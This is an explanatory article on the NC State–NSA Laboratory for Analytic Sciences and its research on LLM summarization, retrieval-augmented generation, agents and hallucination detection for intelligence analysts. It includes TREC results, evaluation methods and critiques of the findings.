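# The Laboratory for Analytic Sciences and Large Language Models for Intelligence Analysts

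## The laboratory and its goal of a tailored report for every analyst

The Laboratory for Analytic Sciences (LAS) is a research collaboration between North Carolina State University (NC State) in Raleigh and the National Security Agency (NSA), the US agency that gathers foreign signals intelligence and protects national security systems. It develops methods and software for intelligence analysts. Since 2023, much of its public work has concerned large language models (LLMs), which learn from large amounts of text and generate text in response to a prompt. LAS studies whether they can find, condense and check material that an analyst would otherwise read in full. Outsiders see this work mostly through the Summer Conference on Applied Data Science (SCADS), an eight-week research workshop that LAS has run every year since 2022. The workshop's first goal was the tailored daily report (TLDR),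 a briefing generated automatically to suit one analyst's work.

### An NSA laboratory on a university campus

The two partners announced LAS in August 2013, when the problem was still called "big data". According to NSA (2013), the agency's Research Directorate took the lead in organizing the research program, and Michael Wertheimer, then its director, spoke of immersing intelligence analysts among the university's scientists. The agency expected the laboratory to bring 100 jobs to the area within five years.

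NC State called the NSA's grant the largest sponsored research contract in its history but withheld the amount and the number of staff, citing the confidentiality of the work. McClatchy's newspaper report *NSA establishes $60 million data analytics lab at NC State* (2013) put the grant at $60.75 million, three times any earlier award to the university. That figure does not indicate the present budget. The University of Maryland's *The Laboratory for Analytic Science at NC State University* (2025) reports that the Department of Defense, the NSA's parent department, funded year-long LAS projects for 2025 under 17 faculty members from 11 universities and three companies.

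NC State's *Laboratory for Analytic Sciences (LAS)* describes LAS as a core government team with academic and industry partners. Students join in the summer. One of the 2026 interns in NC State's *Meet the LAS Summer Interns* was building tests of how well LLMs negotiate in strategy games and retrieve a single fact from a large body of text. Entering the laboratory requires a security clearance, but the plan from the start was for ordinary faculty laboratories to do part of the basic research at the unclassified level.

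### The analyst's material and the terms for condensing it

An intelligence analyst answers questions for customers, typically officials or commanders with a decision to make. More new material arrives every day than anyone could read. Much of it comes as recordings, videos, diagrams, spreadsheets or code, and it may be in any of several languages. The analyst has to pick out the few items that bear on the question, fit them to what is already known, and write up the result. Most analysts also belong to a team and spend some of the day finding out what their colleagues are doing. DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *NSA wants AI to help analysts sift vast data troves* that the NSA's cybersecurity chief expects AI to make tasks that take days or weeks "much faster".

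Summarizing text is the part of this job that LLMs most obviously suit. An extractive summary copies sentences from the source, while an abstractive summary restates the source in new sentences. Extractive summaries are safer because every sentence appears in the source, but a sentence can still mislead out of context, and a copied "he" may be separated from the name it refers to. Abstractive summaries read better and can combine several documents into one account, but the model can add information that appears in none of them. In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a system searches a document collection and gives the passages it finds to an LLM, which uses them to write its answer.

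LAS researchers use the word "hallucination" for generated text that is irrelevant to the source or can't be attributed to it. This differs from the everyday meaning, which is closer to "something false that the model made up." Suppose a field report reads, "The delegation landed in Sydney, the capital of Australia, on Monday," and a summary reads, "The delegation reached Sydney, Australia's capital, on Monday." The summary is false, because the capital is Canberra, but it contains no hallucination under LAS's definition, because every part of it comes from the source. If the summary instead read, "The delegation reached Sydney on Monday. Australia's capital is Canberra," the second sentence would be a hallucination even though it is true, because nothing in the source supports it.

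Faithfulness to the source suits the job because an analyst weighing a source needs to know what it contains, including its mistakes. A writer who confuses Sydney with Canberra may have made other mistakes, and a summary that corrects the error without saying so hides that clue. Faithfulness is also easier to test than truth, because the test requires only the two texts and no outside knowledge. However, a summary of an entirely inaccurate source can get a perfect score for faithfulness while being entirely inaccurate itself.

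### From a daily brief to agents

NC State's *Too Long, Didn't Read* (2022) announced the first Summer Conference on Applied Data Science (SCADS), held from June 13 to August 5 of that year to explore how AI could create brief, tailored daily reports. Crouser, the guest editor of *Selected Papers from the 2022 Summer Conference on Applied Data Science (SCADS)*, writes there that roughly 40 professors, students, industry professionals and government researchers took part. The idea for the workshop came from recommendations by the National Security Commission on AI, the Center for Strategic and International Studies and others.

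SCADS organizes its research around a multi-year "Grand Challenge", and the organizers' first version of it was "the President's Daily Brief (PDB), but for everybody". The President's Daily Brief is a concise summary of important national security information. A large team produces it every day for a very small readership, so ordinary analysts don't have one. If software could do the team's work, each analyst could have a brief on his or her own subjects. Besides a summarizer, this requires a recommender system that first chooses the items, learning from explicit feedback such as ratings and implicit feedback such as the time a reader spends on an item. The data must also be structured so that software can connect items with one another, and the report must be presented in a way that the analyst can understand and has reason to trust.

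All this predates ChatGPT, which came out a few months after the first conference ended. According to NC State's *AI Research for National Security*, the AI system that most of the 2022 participants knew was DALL-E 2, which turns text into images. LLMs became a large part of the research only in 2023, and they were a much better tool for pursuing a goal the laboratory already had.

The goal had begun to change by then. In 2023 the participants considered a report that arrived as an email, a regularly updated web page or an audio recording, and that reminded analysts of what they had been doing the day before and recommended next steps. They also studied analysts' needs more closely and found, contrary to the original idea, that a fully personal report is less useful to someone who works in a team than an overview of what the whole team is doing. That summer's work also produced the Analyst's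 Hierarchy of Needs, which is layered like Maslow's hierarchy of human needs and shows how an analyst's demands on an information system depend on one another. A year later researchers applied it to Bootstrapping, a 2023 prototype of the complete report, and recommended ways to make the tool more personal and easier to use.

In 2024 SCADS brought together 43 researchers from government, industry and universities, and their technical report collected 35 papers. Over half of the researchers worked on summarization in some way, and several teams extended it beyond English text to foreign-language documents, video, network diagrams and captured network traffic. The organizers saw a gap between analysts and developers, who have very different skills and may not understand each other's point of view. Analysts had always given talks about their working day, but in 2024 three of them also spent a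 week each with the project teams, commenting on the research as it progressed.

By the end of that summer, the TLDR could be a recommender, a summarizer, a search engine, a memory aid, a tracker for a team's tasks or a chatbot, among other things. The organizers wrote that a cynic might say three years had turned a defined and scoped tool into "a disparate collection of possibilities". They argued that this variety is what success should look like, because a truly tailored tool lets analysts see and understand data in whatever way works best for them.

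The defence is partly right. The finding about teams shows that a single fixed document was the wrong target, and it was better to learn that from analysts than to build the document anyway. But researchers can judge a daily brief against an analyst's needs. When a chatbot and a task tracker both satisfy the goal, researchers have no common standard for judging results, and after three summers it would be hard to say what result would have counted as failure.

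Much less is public about the 2025 conference. Beforehand, the organizers were not certain that the TLDR would remain the Grand Challenge, but they expected the challenge to involve recommenders, summarization and human-computer interaction. NC State's history of the conference has one line on 2025, about AI that users could tell to reason before answering, and names no project from that summer. The closest evidence is the University of Maryland's description of the year-long LAS projects for 2025, which covered human-machine teaming, content triage (sorting material by how much it deserves attention) and putting machine learning into working use. Their applications included text and audio summaries. These subjects continue the earlier work, but the projects belong to the laboratory's wider program, and the SCADS teams may have worked on something else.

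The 2026 conference was about agents, LLM systems that plan and carry out several steps, such as searches, without an instruction for each. A LAS researcher whom NC State identifies only as Stephen S. opened it with *Star Wars* figurines of C-3PO, who does as he is told, and R2-D2, who makes decisions. LAS and officials across the intelligence agencies had drawn up a "problem book" of nine projects on how agents could help analysts make sense of massive datasets, and the 27 participants finished with 11. The tailored daily report does not appear in the university's account of the summer. The conference was smaller than in 2024, but it may not have produced less, because its 11 projects can't be compared directly with the 35 papers from 2024.

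Whether agents improve on a plain LLM depends on the task. Mahzabin Tamanna, a doctoral student who spent the summer of 2026 at LAS comparing the two, told NC State that some LLMs did as well as full agent systems on certain tasks. She called this one of her most surprising findings. She gave no figures, but the finding is a reason to test an agent against a plain LLM before taking on the agent's extra steps.

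### OpenTLDR

A daily report can be bad because the recommender picked the wrong articles or because the summarizer garbled the right ones. OpenTLDR is an open-source Python framework for telling such cases apart. It grew out of a SCADS 2023 prototype, which LAS developed over a full year. The *opentldr* entry in Ecosyste.ms, a catalog of research software, lists Chris Argenta as the author and April 1, 2024 as the release date.

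The framework builds a report from news-like articles through a series of notebooks, which are documents that contain runnable code and its results. The first notebook initializes the system and the last evaluates the outcome. A workflow tool runs the notebooks in the order given by a list, which the user can edit to add, remove or rearrange steps. The steps share a knowledge graph, a database whose nodes represent things such as articles and whose edges represent the relations between them. OpenTLDR predefines the types of nodes and edges and how they may connect, so a later step can use what an earlier one stored, even if different people wrote them.

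A team with a new summarizer can substitute its own notebook for the old summarizing step, leave the other steps unchanged and run the series again. If the final score changes by more than chance would explain, the new summarizer caused the change. The team can also replace several steps at once and score the overall result. This matters because good components can still produce a poor report, for example when an excellent summary covers an irrelevant article. At SCADS 2024, one team built on the framework to make DIGGER, an environment that turns an analyst's stated information needs into recommendations and summaries.

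OpenTLDR restores some of the discipline lost as the goal widened, because anyone who uses it has to produce a report and score it. But it handles only one format and one kind of input, news-like articles, which are the easiest part of what an analyst receives. Wider use is hard to establish. Its Ecosyste.ms entry shows no stars (bookmarks) or forks (copies) from other programmers on the code-sharing site GitHub, though any use inside government networks would not appear there.

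### Public stand-ins for classified data

Most of the academic and industry participants at SCADS have no security clearance and cannot see the material their tools are meant for, so they work on proxies, which are public data that resemble it. In 2026, NC State reports, these included millions of complaint calls from New York City neighborhoods, a very large collection of user manuals for antique vehicles and power tools, and the emails of Enron, the energy company that collapsed in 2001 after accounting fraud. An earlier team used a Microsoft collection of news articles. A tool that works on a proxy can be expected to work on the real material only to the extent that the two are similar. The organizers regard finding good proxies as a research problem in itself.

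Some teams make their own data. In the 2026 project Playing Telephone in Reverse, the participants wanted to correct the errors that speech recognition makes in noisy recordings, where names and numbers are often wrong. They wrote conversations in several languages and recorded themselves reading them in a restaurant, in a moving car with music on, on a windy day and at a distance from the microphone. They then combined the output of several models and used another model, given the context, to reconcile the differences. The success rate rose from 68% to 80%. Because the team had written the scripts, it knew exactly what a correct transcript should contain, which is seldom the case with real recordings. But people reading a script don't interrupt each other or trail off as they do in conversation, so the gain on real speech could be smaller.

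In a 2024 project, researchers gave an LLM a finished summary and had it write source documents from which that summary could have come. This reverse of summarization, called "elaboration", can produce any number of matched pairs for training a summarizer, although documents written to fit a summary are likely to be tidier than the ones an analyst gets.

The Enron emails are a useful but limited stand-in for the communications of a group under surveillance. The roughly half a million internal messages from about 150 people do not state who reports to whom or who has influence without rank, so an analyst has to infer it from the traffic. In 2026, a team built a dashboard called Missing Accomplice to help with this. Its LLM answers questions by running fixed queries on a graph of the communications, not from its own reading of the emails, and each finding includes the underlying records. When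 an analyst corrects something, the dashboard stores the correction in a separate layer that others can review and leaves the original data unchanged.

Ashley Anderson, a professor of human-centered design at Virginia Tech, used the dashboard to find out whether an organized group of employees had run Enron's cover-up. She told NC State that it had found "a tight, highly active inner circle" managing the company's narrative. The team also ran the system on a larger collection of 2.3 million emails from 82,000 addresses, and the university calls the results positive. That second run helps show whether the software can handle large collections. Anderson's result is harder to weigh because courts and journalists examined the Enron fraud long ago. She knew that there was a conspiracy to look for, and the story is very probably in an LLM's training data. An analyst with a new archive has neither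 advantage, and the people in it may not have conspired at all.

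## Finding source passages and writing a cited answer

A RAG system has to find the few passages relevant to a question before an LLM writes an answer. If the search misses a passage, the answer leaves out its contents, and readers can't tell from a fluent answer that anything is missing. Much of LAS's work has therefore gone into search. Most of the public results come from the Text Retrieval Conference (TREC), a yearly evaluation of search systems that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has run since 1992.

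In 2024, TREC added a contest for RAG systems in which every team worked with the same collection and questions. For each question, a system had to write an answer of at most 400 words, with every sentence citing passages from the collection and no more than 20 passages cited in all. LAS and its partners describe their entry in *Enhancing RAG for Intelligence Analysis* (2025), an article in the NSA's journal *The Next Wave*. The questions came from ordinary web searches, such as "dog age by teeth", so the subjects were nothing like an analyst's. But the collection contained 10,960,555 web pages, which made searching it a serious test.

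### Searching 113 million segments

The organizers split every page into ten-sentence segments, starting a new one every five sentences, which produced 113,520,750 segments. Because the segments overlap, any six consecutive sentences appear together in at least one segment, so the split seldom separates a statement from the sentence that explains it. The drawback is that neighbouring segments share half their text.

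LAS compared three ways of searching these segments. One of them, BM25, dates from 1994 and scores each segment by the words it shares with the question. Rare words count for more than common ones, each repetition adds less than the one before, and long segments get a small penalty. The search is fast because an index lists in advance which segments contain each word. But BM25 can't match different words that mean the same thing, so a page titled "Telling a puppy's years from its incisors" would get no points for "dog age by teeth".

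Nearest-neighbour search compares texts by meaning. A neural network converts the question and every segment into vectors, or long lists of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings get similar vectors. The search returns the segments whose vectors are closest to the question's. An exact search compares the question with all 113.5 million segments, which takes a lot of computing. An approximate search skips most of these comparisons and did about as well in LAS's runs.

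SPLADE (sparse lexical and expansion model), released in 2021, matches words as BM25 does, but first uses a neural network to add related words to both the question and the segments and to give each word a weight. For example, it might add "puppy" to a text containing "dog", or "dental" to one containing "teeth". To score a segment, SPLADE multiplies the two weights of each word that the expanded question and segment share, then adds up the products. Each expanded text still contains only a small part of the vocabulary, so SPLADE can use the same kind of fast index as BM25.

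The extra words make a large difference. In *Laboratory for Analytic Sciences in TREC 2025 RAG and RAGTIME Tracks*, Wang, Conroy and colleagues compared the two methods on the 301 questions of the 2024 contest. On average, 21% of the first ten segments returned by BM25 were relevant, compared with 43% for SPLADE. LLM judges also preferred answers written from nearest-neighbour results to those written from BM25 results.

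Plain word matching is still useful when an analyst is looking for an exact name or part number, which vector search may not distinguish from similar ones. It works only if the name is spelled correctly in the text, and transcripts of noisy recordings often misspell names. The 2026 transcript-repair project is therefore also useful for search.

### From a ranked list to a cited answer

In the fullest version of LAS's 2024 pipeline, as NIST records it, OpenAI's GPT-4o first breaks the question into subquestions. SPLADE then searches separately for the original question and each subquestion. A second model, a "dense" re-ranker, reorders each list of results by comparing vectors. Because it looks only at these shortlists, the pipeline can compare meanings without searching the whole collection that way.

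The next step merges the lists by reciprocal rank fusion. A segment at rank *r* in a list receives 1/(*k* + *r*) points, where *k* is a constant, and its score is the sum of these points across all the lists. With *k* = 10, a value LAS used in 2025, a segment that comes third in two lists scores 2/13, or about 0.15, while a segment that comes first in one list and is missing from the other scores 1/11, or about 0.09. The method therefore favours segments that answer several parts of the question.

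Since neighbouring segments overlap, the top of the merged list can consist largely of the same text. The pipeline therefore uses maximal marginal relevance to pick 20 segments one at a time, each time taking the one that best balances relevance to the question with difference from the segments already picked. GPT-4o then checks each of the 20 for relevance, and only those that pass go into the final prompt. GPT-4o writes the answer from that prompt, which also contains a word-count range, an instruction to include citations in every sentence and an example of the desired output.

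LAS entered five versions that only did the search. SPLADE with the dense re-ranker had the best median precision and recall at 100. Precision at 100 is the share of the first 100 results that are relevant, and recall at 100 is the share of all known relevant segments that appear in those results. Exact nearest-neighbour search with the same re-ranker did especially well in the first 5 and first 20 results but fell behind further down. That weakens the case for SPLADE somewhat, because the model that writes the answer is given only 20 segments.

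Splitting the question did not improve the search, but the full pipeline did slightly better with splitting than without it. The LAS researchers suggest that a single query found relevant segments that repeated one another, and that the pipeline later threw many of them out. This is plausible, but the difference was too small to need an explanation.

### Two prototypes for government work

LAS and its partners also built two prototypes to learn how RAG would suit different tasks. They assessed both by trying them out and published no accuracy figures.

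One prototype classifies government documents line by line. An LLM first divides the document into units that each contain a distinct piece of information. For each unit, the system searches the official classification guidance using both BM25 and vector search. The LLM receives the unit and this guidance, reasons step by step, gives a classification and cites the rules it relied on. A reviewer can then check whether the cited rules apply, which is much easier than checking a classification without citations.

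If the search returns the wrong guidance, the classification is likely to be wrong too, however well the LLM reasons. The model's output was also sometimes too badly formatted for later steps to use easily. Adding examples and rules for when to stop writing helped a great deal, but the researchers still consider unreliable output an unsolved problem. The article does not discuss another risk, which is that a system that processes one unit at a time can't detect when facts in different units are classified in combination. Under US rules, they can be, even if each fact is harmless on its own.

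The other prototype answers questions about a large set of documents with a single search. It worked well when one document contained the answer. For example, when asked what time the flight to Denver left Baltimore/Washington International Airport, it found the right document and gave the time. It did much worse on questions that depend on the whole collection, such as listing every product mentioned. The search may miss some mentions, and the documents it finds may exceed the LLM's context window, the amount of text the model can process at once.

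Processing the documents in batches gets around the limit but creates a new problem. Suppose one report places Person A at a meeting with Person B, another records a payment from B to Person C, and the analyst wants to know how A is connected to C. An LLM given both reports together can connect A to C through B. But the meeting report doesn't mention C and the payment report doesn't mention A, so if they are in separate batches, neither looks relevant and nothing prompts the LLM to carry B's name from one batch to the next. A larger context window makes this rarer, but an archive of millions of documents will exceed any window.

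### Whether agents do better

An agent could in principle read about A, notice B and run a new search for B. For TREC 2025, Wang and colleagues rebuilt LAS's system around agents. The simplest design was a single agent with search tools, and the other three were teams of agents. In the "directed graph" team, agents working in a fixed order researched and rewrote a draft answer. In the "swarm", a planner handed out tasks and received the results. In the "selector" team, a router chose which agent acted next. One agent in that team was a reviewer that could send an answer back for more work but seldom did.

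They compared these designs with LAS's best 2024 entry on 50 of that year's questions. Automatic tools assigned scores from 0 to 100. "Relevance" is the score for the retrieved passages. "Groundedness" appears to be the share of relevant facts included in the answer, and "factuality" measures the answer's consistency with the passages. The last column shows the score for the citations.

| System | Relevance | Groundedness | Factuality | Citations |
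|---|---|---|---|---|
| LAS 2024 pipeline | 55 | 64 | 29 | 30 |
| Single agent | 51 | 72 | 27 | 69 |
| Directed-graph team | 43 | 69 | 28 | 60 |
| Swarm team | 46 | 65 | 37 | 58 |
| Selector team | 59 | 63 | 41 | 63 |

Every agent design roughly doubled the citation score. Results on the other measures were mixed. The single agent gained eight points on groundedness but lost four on relevance and two on factuality. Most of the agents ran on GPT-4.1, a newer model than the GPT-4o used the year before. The newer model can't fully explain the higher citation scores, because the directed-graph team used only the small GPT-4o-mini and still scored 60. The agents also attached fewer citations to each answer, between 5 and 10 compared with about 16 for the 2024 pipeline, which gave them fewer chances to cite badly. The selector team's relevance score is inflated because Wang and colleagues counted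 as retrieved only the documents it cited.

The 2025 questions were longer, typically several sentences. One asked how ethical theories and professional codes affect hiring, leadership and personal conduct. On 25 of these questions, the four agent designs scored within four points of one another on relevance and groundedness. However, the swarm took 155 seconds per answer, compared with 51 for the single agent, and read about nine times as much text. Wang and colleagues concluded that agent workflows can be "very powerful, but they can also be fragile and expensive".

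That test included no ordinary RAG system, but the official results do. In *Overview of the TREC 2025 Retrieval Augmented Generation (RAG) Track*, Upadhyay, Thakur and colleagues (2026) report two kinds of score relevant to this comparison. The content score is the share of vital facts that an answer fully includes. NIST's assessors edited the lists of facts, and either a person or an LLM then matched them to the answers. Citation precision is the average support from the cited passages, with full support counting as 1 and partial support as 0.5. People judged it by checking the first citation in each sentence. The content scores cover 22 questions and the citation scores cover 17.

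*Team IDACCS at TREC 2025*, by Conroy, Green and colleagues, is a useful comparison because the same five researchers wrote both papers. Their "hybrid" system has no agents. A mathematical summarizer copies out the most important sentences, and GPT-4.1 rephrases them. In this contest the system didn't have to search, because the organizers had already retrieved the passages it worked from. The organizers' baseline had the same advantage, since its LLM also wrote from a ready-made list.

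| System | Vital facts, matched by people | Vital facts, matched by an LLM | Citation precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| LAS single agent | 0.37 | 0.50 | 0.37 |
| LAS selector team | 0.30 | 0.46 | 0.44 |
| IDACCS hybrid | 0.19 | 0.26 | 0.79 |
| Organizers' baseline, one version | not scored | 0.45 | 0.51 |

Of the 20 entries that people scored, only one did better than the single agent on content, with 0.39. But the baseline came within 0.05 of the single agent and had clearly better citations. (Another version of the baseline scored 0.47 on content and 0.34 on citations.) The agents' lead over a well-built ordinary pipeline was therefore small, and it did not extend to citations, where LAS's own tests had found the largest gain. LAS had measured that gain with an LLM, and LLMs were more lenient than people here. An LLM assessor gave the single agent's citations 0.58.

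Length may account for some of the content score. In LAS's tests, the single agent's answers averaged 544 words, over the 400-word limit, while the selector team's averaged 359. LAS also entered versions with "trim" in their names, presumably cut to fit the limit. With LLM matching, the single agent's trimmed version scored 0.47 and the team's scored 0.43. Both scores were lower than the originals, but the single agent still led.

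Across the whole field, systems with better citations tended to score lower on content. The entry with the best citation precision, 0.84, had the lowest content score from human judges, 0.06. A system that stays close to its sources can cite them easily but has room for fewer facts. For an analyst who must defend every sentence, the hybrid's citation precision of 0.79 may be worth more than the agent's extra facts. Conroy and colleagues estimate that the hybrid also costs far less, about $0.01 compared with $0.50 for the agents. In a companion contest on news in Arabic, Chinese, English and Russian, hybrid systems also took the top two places for content in the longest reports.

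These results cover GPT-4.1 and its contemporaries. Newer models have improved most at planning and searching over many steps, so agents built on them could have a larger lead. The TREC questions also call for broad surveys and do not test whether an agent can follow a chain from A to C.

Giving an LLM more to do before the search also had mixed effects. In LAS's simplest 2025 search, GPT-4o rewrote the request as a set of questions and joined them into one long SPLADE query. This search scored 0.55 on a 0-to-1 measure of the first 30 results that rewards putting the most relevant segments first. The organizers' SPLADE search, which used no LLM, scored 0.60. LAS raised its score to 0.67, the third-best in the field, by having GPT-4o extract key facts from the first results and then searching again with those facts.

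Wang and colleagues judged the second round not worth the time and computing because it did not improve the first 100 results as a whole. That seems too harsh for RAG, since an answer draws mainly on the top of the list. An analyst who needs everything on a subject could not rely on the first 100 results alone, because even the best search in the contest found less than a quarter of the known relevant segments there.

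### Following links in a graph

Missing Accomplice, the 2026 dashboard for the half-million Enron emails, instead looks for the connection between A and C in a graph of who is in contact with whom. A query for a path from A to C can find B however many messages lie between them. Because the LLM only chooses among fixed queries, it doesn't have to hold the messages in its context window, and the same query returns the same result every time. According to NC State, the developers describe the design as "tool-first, LLM-second".

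*GraphSeek* (2026) uses a similar division of labour. The LLM plans the analysis using a catalogue that describes the data and the available operations, and a separate layer carries out the plan. Because of the catalogue, developers don't have to retrain the model or write very long prompts.

The fixed queries protect against the LLM inventing a link between two people, but it can still pick the wrong query or draw the wrong conclusion from the result. For example, two people who exchange hundreds of emails may be conspirators, or one may be the other's assistant. A graph of emails also omits whatever people arranged by telephone or in person, which may be the most important part of a conspiracy. The team has not published a test comparing the dashboard with ordinary RAG on the same questions, so the only evidence that the dashboard follows links better comes from its design and demonstrations.

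## Scoring summaries and detecting unsupported statements

Researchers normally score a summary by comparing it with one that a person wrote. LAS had no such reference when it compared search methods, because its 120 test questions came from earlier TREC contests, whose assessors had marked the relevant passages but had not written model answers. The laboratory's RAG article in The Next Wave's *AI Collaboration & Partnership* (2025) describes using references written by software, or LLMs as judges, instead.

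### Pyrite summaries

The researchers called their machine-made references "pyrite" summaries, presumably because pyrite is fool's gold and a human reference is called a gold standard. The relevant passages for a question far exceeded the 400-word limit for an answer, so software condensed them into an abstractive summary, an extractive summary and a hybrid, in which GPT-4o paraphrased the extractive one. The researchers then used ROUGE to compare these references with answers an LLM had written from each search method's top 20 segments.

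ROUGE counts the words, or short runs of words, that a summary shares with its reference. One common version, ROUGE-2, counts pairs of adjacent words. Suppose the reference reads "The ship left Odesa on 3 March", which contains six pairs. The summary "The ship left Odesa on 8 March" has the wrong date but shares four of the six. "The vessel departed Odesa on 3 March" is correct but shares only three, so the false summary gets the higher score.

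This weakness matters less when comparing searches. If a search misses relevant passages, the answer tends to lack their vocabulary too, which lowers its ROUGE score. Answers based on BM25, the word-matching method, scored worse than those based on SPLADE or exact nearest-neighbour search, and neither of these two clearly beat the other.

### LLM judges and the two-order rule

For the second substitute, the researchers showed an LLM a question and two summaries and asked which was better, or whether they tied. The judges were GPT-4o and Mixtral 8x7B, an open model. Both tended to prefer whichever summary came first, GPT-4o more strongly. The researchers therefore showed each pair in both orders and counted a win only if the judge preferred the same summary both times, so a judge that always picked the first summary would produce only ties.

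| Comparison | GPT-4o as judge | Mixtral as judge |
|---|---|---|
| BM25 order vs the same segments shuffled | 31 to 28, 61 ties | 34 to 36, 50 ties |
| Nearest neighbour vs BM25 | 56 to 22, 42 ties | 56 to 25, 39 ties |
| SPLADE vs nearest neighbour | 37 to 29, 54 ties | 46 to 27, 47 ties |

The comparison with shuffled segments is a useful control. A judge that tossed a coin for every verdict would, on average, give each method 30 wins and leave 60 ties, and GPT-4o's verdicts almost exactly matched this. The order of the 20 segments apparently made little difference to the summary. The 56 to 22 result for nearest neighbour over BM25 is convincing by comparison, because chance would produce so large a lead less than once in a thousand tries.

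SPLADE's lead over nearest neighbour is much weaker. The article gives p = 0.06 for GPT-4o's verdicts and calls the preference not statistically significant, but it doesn't name the test. Ignoring ties, GPT-4o preferred SPLADE in 37 of 66 comparisons. In 66 fair coin tosses, at least 37 would land heads about 19% of the time, so a one-sided sign test gives p = 0.19, and a two-sided test gives 0.39. For Mixtral's 46 to 27, the one-sided test gives 0.017, close to the article's 0.01. The published counts therefore give weaker evidence of a GPT-4o preference than the article's p-value indicates, though the researchers may have run a different test on the separate verdicts from each order, which the article doesn't publish.

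Showing an LLM judge two summaries in both orders also leaves other biases in place. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) reports that LLM judges favour longer answers, even ones with errors, and often miss subtle factual mistakes. Swapping the summaries doesn't change their lengths, so it can't correct for the preference for longer ones.

### How often LLM judges agree with people

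A narrower question is whether a cited passage supports the sentence that cites it. *Support Evaluation for the TREC 2024 RAG Track* (Thakur, Pradeep and colleagues, 2025) compared GPT-4o's verdicts of full, partial or no support with those of human assessors, using answers from 45 entries to the 2024 TREC contest. On 22 topics, the assessors judged 6,742 sentences without help, and GPT-4o's verdicts matched theirs 56% of the time. Random verdicts in the same proportions would have matched about 34% of the time. On 14 other topics, the assessors saw GPT-4o's verdict before giving their own. Agreement rose to 72%, but some of that rise may come from assessors deferring to GPT-4o.

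GPT-4o's errors tended to overstate support, so it missed many unsupported statements. Working alone, the assessors found no support in 35% of cases, compared with 18% for GPT-4o. When an assessor found no support, GPT-4o agreed about two times in five and usually called the remaining cases partly supported.

The assessor was sometimes wrong. A second person reviewed 537 disagreements between GPT-4o and the original assessor. On the topics judged without help, the reviewer agreed with GPT-4o 51% of the time and with the assessor 31%. Assessors had overlooked supporting text in the middle or at the end of a passage. GPT-4o's errors included confusing related terms, such as police and security specialists, skipping the end of a sentence, and giving partial credit to passages that only shared the sentence's theme.

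Thakur and colleagues conclude that LLM judges can be a reliable alternative to people. This is reasonable for ranking systems, because GPT-4o and the assessors put the 45 entries in a similar order, but it is too strong for deciding whether one sentence is safe to use. Llama 3.1, a second LLM, agreed with GPT-4o far more than with the assessors on the disputed cases. GPT-4o and Mixtral may therefore be making the same mistake when they agree in LAS's experiments.

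The study also contains human scores for LAS's own 2024 answers, which the laboratory was still waiting for when it wrote its article. On the 22 topics, its two entries ranked 34th and 42nd of 45 for citation precision, with scores of 0.31 and 0.17. GPT-4o can't fully explain these low scores, because the organizers' GPT-4o baseline scored 0.65. The LAS entry that split questions into subquestions had the lower score. Judging by the scores, between a quarter and a third of the sentences had no citation, despite the instruction to cite a source in every sentence.

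Automatic scoring works better for content. In *Initial Nugget Evaluation Results for the TREC 2024 RAG Track*, Pradeep, Thakur and colleagues (2024) found a strong correlation across entries between fully automatic and mostly manual scores. But an answer that included every vital fact would get full marks for content even if it also included ten invented ones.

### Comparing assertions

LAS's researchers don't expect to prevent hallucinations soon, so they try to detect them and show them to the analyst. Their more developed method breaks the source and the summary into assertions, then looks for assertions in the summary that have no counterpart in the source. Named entity recognition picks out items such as people, places and organizations, and relation extraction records how they are connected. The results form a small database for each text.

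Software can't compare the two databases word for word, because one may have "left" where the other has "departed". One technique uses questions instead. A model takes an entity or relation from one text and writes a question whose answer is that entity or relation. Another model answers the question from the other text, and a different answer signals a mismatch. Questions drawn from the summary can reveal details that aren't in the source, and questions drawn from the source can reveal what the summary left out.

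The other technique turns each assertion into a vector and measures cosine similarity, which is 1 when two vectors point in the same direction and falls as they diverge. An assertion in the summary with no close match in the source may be a hallucination. Unmatched assertions in the source are usually harmless, since a summary has to leave things out.

In the ship example, the source gives the departure date as 3 March and the summary gives it as 8 March. The two sentences share a ship, a port, an action and a month, so their vectors may be very close. Suppose their similarity is 0.97, while the correct paraphrase about a vessel departing on 3 March scores 0.92 against the source (both figures are invented). Any threshold low enough to accept the correct paraphrase will also accept the wrong date.

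The question technique catches this error if one of the questions is when the ship left, because the two texts give different answers. A question about the port alone would miss it. If relation extraction also left out the date, neither technique would have a date to compare.

LAS's prototype display uses only the vector technique. It shows the source on the left and the summary on the right, with direct matches in green, similar assertions in purple and assertions it can't attribute in yellow. Unused source material stays white. Links between the two texts connect each summary statement to the source assertions behind it, and a separate chart plots all the assertions by similarity.

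The wrong date would probably appear in purple, so an analyst who checked only the yellow passages would miss it. The error might still show up in another panel, which lists the entities that occur in only one of the texts and would include "8 March" if the software treats dates as entities. Checking dates, numbers and names for exact matches, as well as for similarity, would be a simple improvement.

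The article doesn't report what share of hallucinations either technique catches or how many false alarms it produces. Without both figures, readers can't judge whether a display that sends analysts back to the source is worth their time.

Wang and colleagues scored their agents' factuality with a ready-made hallucination detector from the company Vectara. On the 25 questions from 2025, the four designs scored only 16 to 35 out of 100 for factuality, but 62 to 70 for their citations. Answers with mostly sound citations should not be mostly hallucinated. The detector may mark down a whole answer for a few unsupported statements, or the LLM that scored the citations may have been too lenient. Until people check the same answers, neither set of scores is a good estimate of how often the systems hallucinate.

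### Reading uncertainty from inside the model

LAS's other approach to detection is at an earlier stage. The researchers are looking for patterns that accompany hallucinations in an LLM's activations, the numbers its layers compute while processing text. In early tests, they could detect when a model treated an input as unexpected or unlike its training data. In the long term, they aim to connect such patterns with concepts that people understand, so that a warning could also explain what went wrong.

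Detecting unfamiliar input is not the same as detecting hallucinations, because a model can summarize an unfamiliar text correctly or a familiar one incorrectly. Much of what intelligence analysts read is also unlike public text, so a tool that flags unfamiliar material might flag too much to be useful. The article gives no detection rate for this approach either.

Research elsewhere gives some reason for optimism. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) cites evidence that larger models are reasonably calibrated on multiple-choice and true-or-false questions, meaning their confidence roughly matches how often they are right. Hallucinations in RAG answers are harder to spot. *HalluGuard* (2026) compared 12 detectors on RAGTruth, a collection of LLM outputs in which people have marked the hallucinations. Some detectors use internal signals, and others compare repeated answers. In one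 test, the best detector scored about 80 out of 100 and most others scored between 60 and 70. Detectors this accurate could help an analyst decide what to check first, but they are not reliable enough to clear a summary for use.

### Citations that contradict the summary

Citations let analysts check a statement, but software can attach a passage that contradicts it, which LAS researchers call a refutation. At SCADS 2023, a team had software link each summary sentence to its most likely source sentences and asked people to judge the links. *Where did you get that?* (B, Conroy and colleagues, 2025) describes the results for news articles, reports on cyber threats, and short texts about disasters.

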